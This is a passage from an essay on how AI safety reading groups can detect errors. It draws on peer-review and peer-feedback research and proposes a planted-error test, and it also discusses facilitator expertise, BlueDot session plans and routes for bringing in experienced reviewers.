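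Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, ran a larger test with 609 reviewers for the BMJ, a British medical journal. They took three published papers about randomised trials, which assign people to treatments by chance, and added nine major and five minor errors to each. *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports that reviewers found on average 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. That is 29 to 33%, close to the 30% assumed in the earlier calculation about seven readers.

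The error reviewers found most often was biased randomisation, which defeats the purpose of a randomised trial. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejecting a paper pointed it out, compared with fewer than 40% of those who didn't recommend rejection.

These figures may understate what reviewers noticed. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, reviewed a paper in one of the BMJ's tests without knowing that it was a test. In a letter to Times Higher Education, she recalls telling the editors that the paper had fatal flaws, listing three, and offering to look for more if they wanted, which they never asked her to do. She suspects that many other reviewers also stopped after listing a few fatal flaws.

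Schroter and colleagues also thought that some reviewers may have stopped looking for errors once they had found enough to justify rejecting the paper. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the reviewers who did not recommend rejection found fewer errors than those who did. They thought the paper might be publishable, so they had not stopped for that reason, and they still missed most of its errors.

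Planted errors might also be unnaturally hard or easy to find. In *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015) avoided this problem by using a published heart study that already contained 39 discrepancies, meaning pairs of statements or results that couldn't both be true. For example, the heart study reported a figure of 18.1% for a group of 200 patients, which would be 36.2 people. They asked 260 people, from medical students to professors, to search the tables and figures for discrepancies. The readers missed 95.3% of them, and 62% of readers found none.

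Experience made little difference. Half of the readers were medical students. The others did slightly better, but the median reader in each half found nothing. People with more publications also did only slightly better (a correlation of 0.13). Knowing medicine gave little advantage in this task because the check was a simple division by 200. Experience probably matters more for errors of method, as it did for the usability specialists in Nielsen and Landauer's banking study.

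Many readers also didn't do what Cole and colleagues had asked. When questioned afterwards, only 30% described looking for discrepancies in both of the main tables. Others had compared the two groups of patients or thought about the study's conclusions, as people normally do when they read a paper. Members of a reading group who "read it critically" at home may likewise think about whether they believe the conclusion and never check a number.

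Some discrepancies were much harder to find than others. None of the 260 readers noticed that the figures implied a patient with a heart failure grade of −24.8, on a scale with no negative grades. If each reader had had the same 4.7% chance of finding any given discrepancy, the group would almost certainly have found them all. The readers did find two discrepancies that Cole and colleagues had missed in their own, much longer analysis.

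### Whether training helps

After the first paper, Schroter and colleagues gave some of the BMJ reviewers a day's workshop and sent others exercises to work through at home. On the second paper, the workshop group found 2.96 of the nine major errors and the home-study group 3.14, about one more than the 2.13 found by reviewers without training. Six months after the training, the gap had narrowed and could have been due to chance.

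Of the reviewers who rated the workshop, 81% thought their reviews would improve. But when editors who didn't know who had been trained scored the reviews from 1 to 5, the workshop group scored only 0.16 points higher than the untrained group. Schroter and colleagues had decided beforehand that a difference below 0.4 would not matter to an editor.

Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence, reviewed ten studies and concluded that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combined four trials with 616 reviewers and found no effect on the quality of their reports, though results varied considerably between trials. In one trial, new reviewers discussed each report with a senior reviewer before submitting it.

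It is also hard to predict who will review well. Callaham and Tercier (2007), in *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*, compared editors' ratings of 2,856 reviews with the backgrounds of the 306 reviewers. They found no type of formal training or experience that predicted good reviews, according to the overview *Peer Review*. However, Schroter and colleagues cite earlier research in which people with longer training in statistics or epidemiology wrote better reviews. Both results rely on editors' opinions of the reviews, and those opinions may depend on tone and thoroughness as well as on the errors the reviewers found.

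Training may work better if it is longer and closer to the task. In *Problem-Based Training Improves Recognition of Patient Hazards by Advanced Medical Students*, 123 students looked for twelve dangers in a fictional patient's chart. The paper reports that students became better at recognising the dangers after 15 hours of training in reading such charts. A BlueDot course includes about as many hours of discussion, but participants spend most of them talking about ideas rather than looking for faults in a text.

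### Beginners with a checklist

The most encouraging result for peers comes from people who had never reviewed a trial. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019) gave each of 119 beginners one manuscript, a short online training module and a checklist. The beginners had to say whether the manuscript left out necessary information about eight topics, such as how the researchers had randomised patients, and whether its main outcome matched the one the researchers had registered in advance. Two experienced reviewers judged the same items to provide the right answers. Chauvin and colleagues then looked at what the journals' own reviewers had written about each manuscript.

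| | Beginners with a checklist | Journals' own reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Real problems they reported | 352 of 421 (84%) | 80 of 421 (19%) |
| Sound items they wrongly criticised | 241 of 650 (37%) | 131 of 650 (20%) |
| Share of their criticisms that were wrong | 41% | 62% |

(The last row follows from the counts above it.)

Each beginner worked alone, while the journals had an average of 2.5 reviewers per manuscript. But the beginners only had to check these nine items, and nobody had asked the journals' reviewers to check them. The comparison suggests that a beginner with a specific question will find problems that experienced people overlook when they are reading for everything at once, but it is little evidence of who is the better reviewer overall.

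The beginners were new to reviewing, but most were doctors, and about two thirds had some training in judging trial reports. In addition, the test was about missing information, which is easier to put on a checklist than a faulty argument.

The checklist worked best for questions with a plain factual answer. When asked whether the manuscript gave the trial's registration, the beginners caught 16 of 18 omissions and wrongly criticised only 5 of the 101 manuscripts that gave it. When asked whether it gave enough detail about the treatment's harms, they caught 69 of 71 omissions but also criticised 44 of the 48 manuscripts that gave enough. They marked almost every manuscript "incomplete", so an author would learn little from that verdict. This happened partly because, under the checklist, an item was incomplete if any detail was missing, while the experienced reviewers ignored gaps that wouldn't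 matter in practice.

A reading group could expect the same of its own checklists. Newcomers should be able to say reliably whether a paper reports how many prompts the researchers tested, but nearly everyone will probably answer "no" when asked whether it discusses its limitations adequately.

### Doctors who discussed their reviews with a mentor

A paper reading group hopes that its members will get better at judging papers by practising together. Wong, Strowd and colleagues (2017), in *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents*, tested something close to this with 78 American doctors training to be neurologists. Over about a year, each doctor received five manuscripts to review, with ten deliberate errors in each. Half the doctors were also assigned a senior colleague, who was meant to go over each finished review with them.

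The doctors with a mentor felt that they had learned more about research methods from taking part, rating their improvement 3.69 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.61 for those without. But scores on a test of statistics and research methods fell in both groups, by 8.5 percentage points with a mentor and 13.9 without. The final reviews were of about the same quality (3.25 with a mentor and 3.06 without, on a five-point scale). The differences in test scores and review quality could easily have been due to chance.

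This is weak evidence that mentoring doesn't work, because many of the doctors were too busy to do it. Only 44 reviewed the last manuscript, and those who reported on their meetings had attended an average of fewer than three of the four planned. It is better evidence that people can feel they understand papers much better without their test scores or reviews improving. Wong and colleagues also didn't use the number of planted errors found as an outcome, so the doctors might have become better at finding errors without anyone knowing.

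### Comments from peers on student drafts

Much of the research on peer critique comes from writing classes. Cho and Schunn (2007), who developed an online system in which students review each other's papers, note the worry that students are novices and their comments may be less accurate than an expert's. Van Steendam and colleagues (2010) cite earlier work claiming that untrained students mostly point out surface errors. Checking for surface errors would be enough to find the wrong percentage in the probe draft, but not the leak.

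Even so, students who exchange comments tend to write better afterwards. *The impact of formative peer feedback on higher education students' academic writing* combined 24 studies of university students. Students who exchanged comments improved more than students who got no feedback, by 0.91 standard deviations (*g* = 0.91), which would put the average student in the first group ahead of about 82% of the second. The advantage over students who assessed their own drafts was smaller (*g* = 0.33).

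The comparison with teachers is much less certain. A thesis that includes the same analysis, *Peer feedback on academic writing*, puts the difference at 0.46 in favour of peers, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.44 to 1.36. The thesis calls the two "similarly effective", but the interval is too wide to show this, since it is consistent with teachers being moderately better or peers being far better.

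A broader set of 54 controlled studies, covering many subjects from primary school to university, shows smaller effects. Students who assessed each other's work did better than those without assessment (*g* = 0.31) and those whose teachers assessed it (*g* = 0.28). The advantage over self-assessment was 0.23, which could be due to chance. The benefit was also uncertain when researchers tested students on a very different task, such as a final exam after peer comments on assignments.

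One possible reason students outperformed teachers is that students take comments from classmates less personally. Another is that most of these students also gave comments and learned from doing so. Students are unlikely to have done better by finding more mistakes, since teachers know more.

There are good reasons to expect that reviewing other people's drafts improves the reviewer's own writing. Cho and Schunn, writing about students' explanations to each other, say that a reviewer has to understand the criteria, find problems in the draft, decide which ones matter and explain them. These tasks are practice for revising one's own work. In 2009, Lundstrom and Baker reported that students who assessed a classmate's writing improved their own writing more than students who received the assessments. In an experiment that Graner published in 1987, students who both gave and received comments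 did no better than students who only gave them. Wu and Schunn (2021) caution that experiments separating giving comments from receiving them, including Lundstrom and Baker's, took place under somewhat artificial conditions.

If the effect is real, a member who spends an hour on someone else's draft may benefit even if the author already knew about every problem. But a critic who objects to something correct is practising a mistake, and will only find out if the author or someone else replies.

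None of these results shows how many errors the students found. A draft can improve because its author spent more time on it, saw how a classmate had organised theirs, or had a reader to write for. If seven peers helped the author of the probe draft write a clearer introduction and explain the method properly, a teacher would give it a better grade even if the leak were still there. A group that wants to know whether its members catch mistakes has to count the mistakes they find.

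### What AI safety groups report about themselves

AI safety groups mostly count things other than the errors readers catch. The European Network for AI Safety (ENAIS) runs AI Safety Collab, in which local groups teach a shared eight-week course with an optional project afterwards. In its 2025 call for groups to join, ENAIS reported that 63% of participants in earlier rounds had completed them and that satisfaction was 8.9 out of 10.

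More than 50 people took part in the activities of the AI safety group at the University of British Columbia, which included a technical introduction and a policy reading group. The group's founders surveyed members before and after, and concluded from the answers and from facilitators' impressions that people had become only slightly more inclined towards a career in AI safety. A change in career interest doesn't show whether members got better at finding flaws in papers.

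Asking participants whether they are satisfied can't replace testing them. The BMJ reviewers and the neurologists with mentors were pleased with what they had learned, but tests showed little or no improvement. Course participants probably enjoy a discussion where everybody agrees at least as much as one where somebody criticizes their argument in detail.

Completion rates show whether a course kept people interested, and someone who leaves in week two gets little criticism. Dropouts can also make a course look more effective than it is. In the BMJ trial, reviewers who dropped out after the first paper had found an average of 2.11 of its major errors, compared with 2.67 for those who stayed. If a course also lost its weaker readers, those who finished would be better on average at finding errors than those who signed up, even if nobody had learned anything.

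### A test that a group could run in one evening

*Problems with Peer Review Shine a Light on Gaps in Scientific Training* suggests giving journal reviewers test manuscripts to measure how well they identify problems with methods and analysis. A reading group could do this with one short text in about two hours.

The organiser needs a draft of about three pages that nobody in the group has read, and the author's permission to alter it. An unpublished draft is best because readers can't look up the original. Some of the BMJ reviewers searched for the test papers and found the originals. Some then assumed that the paper must be good, and others realised that somebody had tampered with it.

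The organiser then plants ten errors. These could be two wrong numbers, two conclusions that don't follow, three flaws in the method, two claims that a well-known paper has refuted, and one data leak that readers would notice only if they opened an attached note on how the author prepared the data. The organiser also marks ten sound passages on their own copy, including a few that look suspicious but are correct, such as a probe result that the author refuses to overinterpret. Someone who knows the topic should check that the errors are errors and the sound passages are sound.

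An evening could go like this:

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | The organiser explains the task and gives one example of an error that would count |
| 40 minutes | Members read alone and write down every problem, where it is and why it is wrong |
| 30 minutes | Members discuss their lists and agree on a joint one |
| 30 minutes | The organiser goes through the errors and the sound passages |

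Members should be told that the text contains errors, but not how many. The instructions have to ask for every problem, because an experienced member may otherwise stop at the third fatal one, as Greenhalgh did. Members can search for earlier work, but they should not ask a language model to review the text, because the group would then be testing the model instead of its members.

Two people who can't see the names should score the lists. An objection counts as a hit if it identifies the planted error and says roughly what is wrong with it, so "the results section seems off" does not count. The hit rate is the number of hits divided by ten. An objection to one of the ten marked sound passages is a false alarm, and the false alarm rate is the number of false alarms divided by ten. If a member objects to something else in the text, the scorers should check whether it is a real mistake that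 the organiser missed, as two of the discrepancies in Cole's study were. They can list these other objections separately, whether right or wrong.

The group should look at both rates together, because a member who objects to everything will score well on hits.

Comparing the joint list with the members' individual lists shows what the discussion changed. If members had found seven different errors before the discussion and the joint list contains only five, they were talked out of two correct objections or forgot to mention them. If the joint list contains eight, the discussion turned up an error that nobody had found alone. It also helps to compare false alarms, because a discussion that removes six wrong objections and loses one right one may still be worthwhile.

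The group also needs a comparison reader, ideally someone who has done research on the topic. This person reads the same text alone for the same 40 minutes, without having seen the errors, and can take part by email. Without such a reader, a group that finds four errors out of ten can't tell whether its members read badly or the errors were hard to find. Comparing which errors each side found also helps. If the comparison reader's only extra finds are the two refuted claims, members may need to search the literature more, but not necessarily read more carefully.

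Two or three comparison readers would be much better than one. *Keep calm and carry on* reports that the BMJ reviewers' scores on the first paper averaged 2.58 with a standard deviation of 1.9, so a single experienced reader could easily find one error or five.

Individual members' scores call for the same caution. Someone who finds 30% of such errors in the long run has about a 92% chance of finding between one and five on a ten-error test, so one evening's results are a poor basis for ranking people. The group's average is more reliable, but it still depends on the text. BMJ reviewers with no training found 2.13 major errors in the second paper and 2.71 in the third, and a reading group might easily mistake a similar rise for an effect of its meetings.

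A group that wants to know whether its members improve over a semester should prepare two texts. Half of the members, chosen at random, read the first text at the start and the second at the end, and the other half read them in the opposite order, so any difference in difficulty affects both evenings equally. The organiser has to collect the copies after the first evening and explain the answers only on the final one, since otherwise members will tell each other where the errors are. The comparison should include only people who attended both evenings.

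## What a facilitator can and cannot correct

A facilitator who knows nothing about AI safety can still see that two members disagree, or that someone hasn't spoken for half an hour. To see that the whole group is wrong about the same thing, the facilitator needs to know the right answer or have it in front of them. The organiser of a planted-error test has a list of the errors, and can use it to tell members afterwards which objections were right. The facilitator of an ordinary discussion has no such list.

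*Ten quick tips for creating an effective lesson* gives teachers a rule for multiple-choice votes. If everyone has the right answer, the teacher moves on. If everyone has the same wrong answer, the teacher addresses that misconception. If the answers are mixed, students discuss them in small groups and vote again. A facilitator who doesn't know the answer can't tell whether a unanimous vote is right or wrong, and so can follow only the last part of this rule.

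### Running a discussion and knowing the subject

BlueDot's earlier training for facilitators lasted two weeks and covered "facilitation skill, rather than AI safety knowledge", according to an undated page from AI Safety Fundamentals, the name BlueDot then used for its courses. Applicants had to know the curriculum and have worked in a relevant area, such as machine learning research or public policy. Experience of AI safety research was welcome but optional, so a machine learning researcher could qualify while knowing little about AI safety beyond the course readings.

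Alexander Saeri and Michael Noetel, two academics, helped BlueDot revise its facilitator training in early 2023. They write in *What we learned from training EA community members in facilitation skills* that BlueDot's trainees already knew the subject and needed to learn how to lead a group. In a similar course for effective altruism organisers, they taught a cycle of six steps: ask a question, pause, pick someone, listen, elaborate on what the person said, and summarise. This should help quiet members to speak, but a facilitator could follow all six steps after a wrong answer and still repeat the mistake in the summary.

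BlueDot Impact now promises experts who will answer technical questions and challenge participants' assumptions. Its job advert, *Facilitator*, asks for knowledge well beyond the curriculum and rules out people with no direct experience in the field. However, that experience can be in research, governance or "fieldbuilding" (recruiting and supporting other people), so a facilitator with a fieldbuilding background may not know how a probe works.

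Applicants' knowledge is also hard to check. BlueDot Impact once asked would-be facilitators how much of the course content they were familiar with. It dropped the question because asking did little to help evaluate them and confused everyone interviewed, according to its *Systems and processes retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*.

Official cohorts were one of two ways local groups have been able to use BlueDot's courses. In *Running Versions of BlueDot Impact's Courses (2026)*, Landes (2026) invited people to propose these cohorts, for which BlueDot would select the participants and pay the facilitator. The facilitator needed either experience leading a BlueDot course or "deep existing context" in the field. Experience leading a course shows that someone can run a discussion, and deep context shows that they know the subject, but Landes required only one of them. The current version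 of the guide on BlueDot's blog no longer mentions official cohorts.

Anyone can run an independent version of a BlueDot Impact course without approval, as long as they credit BlueDot and don't present the course as BlueDot's own. BlueDot lets them use its exercises, sample answers, discussion documents and facilitator training materials, but it won't train their facilitators. It provides everything "as is", so nobody at BlueDot is responsible for noticing that a group has misunderstood a reading. Organisers may get no outside check on what their members believe unless they arrange one.

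*Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* reports that about 130 people enrolled in the two student clubs' 13 introductory groups in autumn 2022, each led by someone with experience in AI safety research. Most facilitators across the clubs' reading groups were doctoral students, and all but one had done research on their group's topic. The organisers thought this improved the discussions and made the programme more credible, but they had no groups with less experienced facilitators for comparison. Only about 60 participants were still attending when they wrote the update.

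Few clubs could copy this. An organiser at the University of Southern California commented that nobody in their group had comparable research experience. At the other extreme, *I made an AI safety fellowship* describes an eight-week course in Christchurch, New Zealand, which students built from BlueDot's materials and about nine people attended each week. The organiser reports learning a lot from teaching it, which suggests that some of the material was new to them.

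### Peer discussion, an instructor, or both

A classroom experiment gives some idea of what a group loses if it has no instructor. Smith, Wood and colleagues (2011), in *Combining Peer Discussion with Instructor Explanation Increases Student Learning*, extended the 2009 genetics experiment with data from 150 students in a course for biology majors and 62 in a course for non-majors. Students answered a question alone. One of three things then happened:

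- They discussed the question with their neighbours, voted again and heard which answer was right, but got no explanation.
- The instructor asked for volunteers' reasons, explained the answer and took questions.
- They discussed it and voted again, and then the instructor did the same.

Finally, each student individually answered a new question on the same concept. The researchers randomized which treatment each pair of questions got and which question came first. The non-majors never had discussion without an explanation.

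The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement each student made, using 100 × (second score − first score) / (100 − first score). Going from 50% to 75% counts as a gain of 50%, as does going from 80% to 90%. For the majors, discussion alone and explanation alone produced about the same gain on the new question. Combining them produced about twice the gain of explanation alone for both majors and non-majors.

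The combination also took longer, with majors spending an average of 4 minutes 42 seconds on the first question, compared with 1 minute 54 seconds for the explanation alone. The extra time probably doesn't fully explain the difference, because the non-majors' gain also roughly doubled while their time rose only by about half, from 3 minutes 19 seconds to 5 minutes 5 seconds. The researchers also cite a 2009 experiment by Lasry and colleagues in which students spent a minute discussing a question, thinking silently or looking at a cartoon, and their answers improved most after discussion. But nobody tested a longer explanation, so some of the advantage may have come from the extra minutes.

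Students who did well on the questions gained least when they only heard the instructor's explanation. The weakest non-majors gained almost as much from the explanation alone as from the combination. The researchers suspect that these students were less likely to think they could learn from their classmates. If so, newcomers in a mixed AI safety group may particularly need someone who can explain the answer.

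Discussion worked as well as an explanation for the majors, but these students heard the right answer before they tried the new question. A reading group in which nobody knows the answer has less help than even the discussion-only students had. In the 2009 experiment, students improved before hearing any answer, but about half of them had been right to begin with.

Discussion is less reliable when most people start out wrong. In a chemical thermodynamics course, Brooks and Koretsky (2011) had students vote, discuss and vote again, explaining their answer in writing each time. According to a teaching guide from the American Society for Cell Biology (ASCB), students tended to move to the most common answer whether or not it was right. Significantly more students corrected a mistake than abandoned a right answer when the most common answer was right, but the difference was not significant when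 it was wrong. An instructor may be crucial when the most common answer is wrong, according to the guide, which fits Koriat's results with pairs.

### One session, activity by activity

BlueDot Impact's *Template Session Plan* from March 2024, which BlueDot replaced that June, sets out each activity to the minute and shows where a facilitator might step in. Its third session is about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and constitutional AI. In constitutional AI, a model revises its answers according to written principles, and an AI system then does much of the answer comparison that people do in RLHF.

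| Minutes | Activity | Where a wrong belief could surface | Who could correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | Members write questions and takeaways, read each other's and discuss them | In a takeaway, but seldom in a question | Anyone who comments |
| 20–24 | One member summarises constitutional AI | In that member's summary | Anyone who opens the paper |
| 24–28 | Everyone writes from memory how they would use RLHF to build an assistant that follows Wikipedia's style guide | In every member's text | A facilitator who reads the texts and knows the method |
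| 28–38 | Pairs compare their understanding | Wherever the partners differ | The partner, or a visiting facilitator |
| 38–50 | One or two members report back, then everyone writes a takeaway | In the reports and takeaways | The whole group |
| 55–69 | Members explain why RLHF might cause a known problem, then compare reasons in pairs | In the explanations | Someone who knows the research |
| 69–83 | Members discuss remedies with a new partner, then try to make a chatbot show a problem | In a failed prediction | The member who runs the test |
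| 83–95 | One or two members report back | In the reports | The whole group |
| 95–110 | Members write and discuss takeaways | In the takeaways | The facilitator, probably after the call |

Suppose a member has the misconception described earlier, that people score every answer during training. They have no reason to ask about it in the first twenty minutes, because they aren't confused. It becomes visible in the writing exercise, when they write that Wikipedia editors would rate each answer. A partner who knows that a reward model does the rating can then object.

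The plan's first question for pairs is whether there is anything about RLHF that they are both uncertain about or disagree on. This won't help them find a mistaken belief they share, because they are neither uncertain about it nor in disagreement. If six of eight members have the belief, at least two of the four pairs will share it, since the other two members can join at most two pairs.

The plan warns that this part often confuses people and tells the facilitator to visit the breakout rooms. With four pairs and ten minutes, each pair gets about two and a half minutes. It would be quicker to read all eight summaries in the shared document and look for any that leave out the reward model. Someone who has never heard of a reward model wouldn't notice it was missing.

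Mistakes are harder to correct in the second half. Each member takes one of ten problems, such as a chatbot making things up, and guesses how RLHF might cause it. Members then try to make a real chatbot show one of the problems. A demonstration can confirm that a chatbot invents sources, but not that RLHF is the reason. Models without RLHF also make things up, so a knowledgeable facilitator could ask what RLHF adds. A peer facilitator might treat the demonstration as proof that RLHF is the cause.

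The plan also includes the question of whether each problem is outer misalignment, inner misalignment, or neither. More than one answer may be defensible, as with the AI that kidnaps people to ask them easy questions. In such cases, an expert can help by pointing this out instead of choosing one answer.

### When the facilitator is a fellow student

Written exercises and sample answers can help a facilitator make up for some missing knowledge. In a guide on BlueDot Impact's blog, a biosecurity facilitator recommends writing out the "correct" answer to each exercise before the session and refining it afterwards, because this makes it easier to challenge what participants say. A student facilitator who can't do this could start from BlueDot's sample answers.

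Members would have to hand in their work before the call so that the student facilitator can compare it with the sample answer and count how many differ. If seven out of eight say that people score every answer, and the sample answer describes a reward model, the student has found a shared misconception without needing to recognise it on their own. They can then ask the group to find the relevant passage in the paper. This takes time. BlueDot pays its own facilitators for three hours of preparation per session, including reviewing exercise responses.

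What participants write may also show who has the best reasons. In Brooks and Koretsky's course, when most of the class favoured a wrong answer, the students who chose the right one after discussion were less confident than the others but wrote the best explanations. A facilitator who had read the explanations could invite one of those students to speak first.

It is probably best to show the sample answer only after members have argued for their own. The students in the 2011 experiment learned most when discussion came before the explanation, and members who see an official answer first may simply defend it. Revealing the answer afterwards would give the group roughly what the discussion-only students had. A sample answer can't replace an instructor who answers follow-up questions or explains why a wrong answer is tempting.

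A sample answer can also lead to false corrections. If a member proposes another valid way to train the Wikipedia assistant, a student facilitator who knows only the sample answer may mark it wrong. For a question about how likely a threat is, the sample may be just one reasonable view. The facilitator could ask the member where their answer conflicts with the sample, and leave the point open if the reading doesn't settle it. If the reading and the sample answer contain the same mistake, comparing them won't reveal it.

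### The costs of expertise

A facilitator who knows more can also make members less willing to disagree. Newcomers already tend to assume that someone cleverer has checked an argument, and now that person is leading the discussion and may know people who are hiring. BlueDot partly addresses this by advertising for facilitators who draw out ideas with questions instead of lecturing. But a facilitator who knows that everyone is wrong and only asks another open question may leave the mistake in place. In the most successful version of the 2011 experiment, the instructor listened to students' reasons and then explained the answer.

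A facilitator's expertise also varies by topic. Someone who evaluates models for dangerous abilities may be little better than a peer in the week on interpretability, which several participants in BlueDot's June 2024 course found very difficult. Members may trust the facilitator just as much that week. The Harvard and MIT organisers mostly avoided this by matching facilitators to topics, but that is harder in a broad introductory course with one facilitator throughout. A facilitator can reduce the problem by saying which answers they know from their own work and which they got from the reading.

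Teaching a course doesn't necessarily correct the mistakes a facilitator learned from it. The first participants in the Cambridge curriculum were group leaders preparing to run it themselves, so they could pass any misreading on to their own groups. Each cohort that agreed with a facilitator would make that facilitator more confident, just as agreement made Koriat's pairs more confident.

A facilitator who teaches many groups could pass a mistaken explanation on to all of them. BlueDot Impact's *Teaching Fellow, AI Alignment*, another job advert, describes facilitators who lead five to ten cohorts of six to eight students, or 30 to 80 people. These facilitators are also well placed to notice that a reading is unclear, because they may hear the same wrong answer in several cohorts. BlueDot says they provide better learning and more nuanced feedback on the curriculum, though the advert gives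 no data.

Facilitators who know the field from elsewhere can also find faults in the course itself. The Harvard and MIT organisers watched how the first groups each week responded to a text, and if people weren't getting much out of it, they tried to replace it before the other groups met. BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* reports that some facilitators thought the course might not be clear enough about its focus on catastrophic risks, and BlueDot agreed. One facilitator also suggested that the techniques taught in the course didn't help people understand how to address the fundamental problems of alignment. A student who had learned about the field only from that course would have struggled to raise either objection.

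## How groups bring in experienced reviewers

A group led by a fellow student can still invite an experienced person for an hour, or send a member to work with one for a summer. How much that person can correct depends largely on what they get to see. A visitor who hears a one-minute question can clear up a misreading, but finding the leak in the probe draft would require learning how the author prepared the data.

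### Speakers and feedback events

The easiest thing to ask of a researcher is probably a talk about work they have already finished. The Center for AI Safety, an American research nonprofit, has run a fortnightly reading event with invited outside authors. The author presents and takes short questions for 40 minutes, followed by 20 minutes of longer questions and discussion. The organisers don't ask for slides, to keep the preparation light. A student group could invite authors on the same terms.

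An author can correct a misreading of their own paper on the spot, though authors are less reliable judges of whether their paper is any good. An author presented at 15 sessions of the Tuesday evaluations group, so members could be corrected this way there. But a speaker normally reads nothing that the members wrote, so they only learn about misunderstandings that come up in questions. If everyone has misread the paper in the same way, nobody has a reason to ask. The day before the session, the organiser could send the speaker each member's two-sentence summary of the main result. The speaker can read eight of these in a few minutes and start with whatever most of them got wrong.

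At a feedback event, learners present their work and visitors comment on it. *AI Safety Research Exchange*, a listing for a meeting in Singapore, invites people to give lightning talks on current projects and get feedback on early-stage ideas. AI Safety Camp, where teams work on safety projects, has held a weekend of 10-minute final talks, with breakout rooms for questions after every five or six talks.

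A 10-minute talk has room for the idea and the main result, but the speaker will probably leave out details such as when they rephrased the answers. A comment on an early idea can save weeks of work, but by the final talk the team may have no time left to act on criticism. At an open event, the organiser also can't be sure that anyone in the room knows the topic. It is safer to invite one or two specific people and send them the drafts.

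### Researchers who supervise projects

In 2022 Oxford's AI safety group was organising summer projects with local researchers as mentors, who would see the work while it was still changing. The Oxford AI Safety Initiative (OAISI) became independent in summer 2024, according to its *About Us* page. It has also run a weekly dinner where researchers discuss new technical work, and a four-hour project evening every Thursday in term. OAISI asks safety researchers visiting Oxford to get in touch, which requires almost no resources and could work in any city that researchers pass through.

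AI Safety Hub ran a more formal version in the summer of 2023. Teams of three to five early-career researchers worked for 12 weeks under a more senior safety researcher and tried to produce a paper. Workshops accepted papers from three teams. This suggests other researchers found the work respectable, though it's unclear how much of this was due to the supervisors.

Most groups don't have as many researchers nearby as Oxford does, so their members have to look elsewhere for experienced reviewers. Cambridge AI Safety Hub's *Summer research fellowship for computer science students* (2026) invited University of Florida students to apply for a programme that matches them with researchers from AI companies, think tanks and universities. Participants fly to Britain for a week in July to start a project, then continue it remotely until September.

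SPAR is a fully remote program run by Kairos that doesn't require research experience. In spring 2026 it offered more than 130 three-month projects, most of which take a participant 5 to 20 hours a week. In autumn 2025, according to Kairos, it had 309 participants on 80 projects, or about four per project. Mentors can choose to give between 2 and 10 hours a week, so a mentor who gives two hours to a team of four spends the equivalent of half an hour a week on each participant. According to an older version of its website, SPAR generally expects mentors to meet the team weekly and each participant every week or two.

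SPAR typically looks for mentors with about as much research experience as a late-stage doctoral student, and its call for mentors doesn't require previous mentoring experience. These mentors should be able to spot data leakage or a missing control. They are less likely to notice that the whole project is a bad idea, because they usually proposed it and SPAR advertises to mentors that participants will advance their research agenda. Participants who want to know whether the research question matters would do better to ask someone with no stake in the answer.

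### A weekly check-in shared by nine people

BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety Project Sprint* gives participants less of an expert's time than a supervisor would, but it is open to people who wouldn't get a supervisor. It is now listed as 25 hours of work. Each participant posts regular updates and joins a weekly hour-long call with about eight peers and an AI safety expert. If nine participants split the hour equally, each gets under seven minutes. BlueDot says the expert can debug an approach and judge ideas for extending it. It also promises "answers in hours, not days", so participants can presumably ask questions between calls.

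In seven minutes, the expert can ask the participant with the probe draft how they split the data, but can't read the draft. Participants can get more out of the time by sending one specific question in advance, with the relevant paragraph or code. They also hear the expert's advice to the other eight, so one warning about leakage could help several projects.

| Route | What the experienced person usually sees | How often |
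|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Members' questions | Once |
| Feedback event | A talk of about 10 minutes | Once, sometimes near the end of a project |
| BlueDot project course | Progress updates, and about 7 minutes of discussion per participant | Weekly |
| SPAR and summer projects | The plan, the work in progress and the draft | Often weekly, for about three months |

Supervised projects mainly benefit the few members who get a place. The rest of the group benefits only if those members come back and use what they learned to critique other people's drafts.

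### What Pathfinder mentors are for

A university group with a grant from Kairos's Pathfinder Fellowship has a mentor, who only advises the organisers on running the group and does not review research. According to Kairos's *Apply as a Mentor*, mentors hold three weekly one-hour calls with the organiser, then talk monthly or every two months. Mentors should be "encouraging, supportive, and warm". Kairos has paid them $100 for the first three calls and $300 for continuing through the semester.

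Some of these mentors may also be good researchers, but Kairos doesn't select them for that or ask them to read members' work. They could, however, introduce the organiser to people who can review it, and the group can spend some of its grant on bringing those people in as speakers.

### Whether to hear the expert before the group agrees

Once a group has found an expert, it has to decide when to consult them. Members may be harder to correct after they have settled on a view, though it seems natural for them to talk first and then ask the expert whether the view they reached is right.

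In *The Cost of Collaboration*, Minson and Mueller (2012) asked people to estimate quantities and then offered them other participants' estimates. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Two Heads Are Not Always Better Than One*, 252 people estimated nine figures about American geography, population and commerce, either alone or in pairs after a discussion, and could then revise their estimates. They started each round with a $30 bonus and lost $1 for every percentage point of error.

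Pairs were more confident than individuals and changed their estimates less. They had started out marginally more accurate, but this advantage disappeared after the revisions. If pairs had given the outside estimates as much weight as individuals did, their final answers would have been significantly more accurate.

Researchers measure this weight by how far people move towards the advice. Someone who first says 40%, hears 60% and changes their answer to 44% has moved 4 of the 20 points, so they gave the advice a weight of 20%.

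Other psychologists objected that pairs should adjust their estimates less than individuals do in response to outside advice. An individual who hears one other opinion has two to combine, so each deserves half the weight. A pair already has two opinions, so a third deserves only one third. Minson and Mueller (2013) replied that this holds only if the two people formed their opinions independently, whereas the pairs in their study had talked from the start. The pairs' joint estimates were off by 40.4 percentage points on average, while averaging the estimates of two people who had worked alone gave an error of 34.4. A joint estimate therefore deserved less weight than two independent opinions, and the ideal weight for outside advice was still about half.

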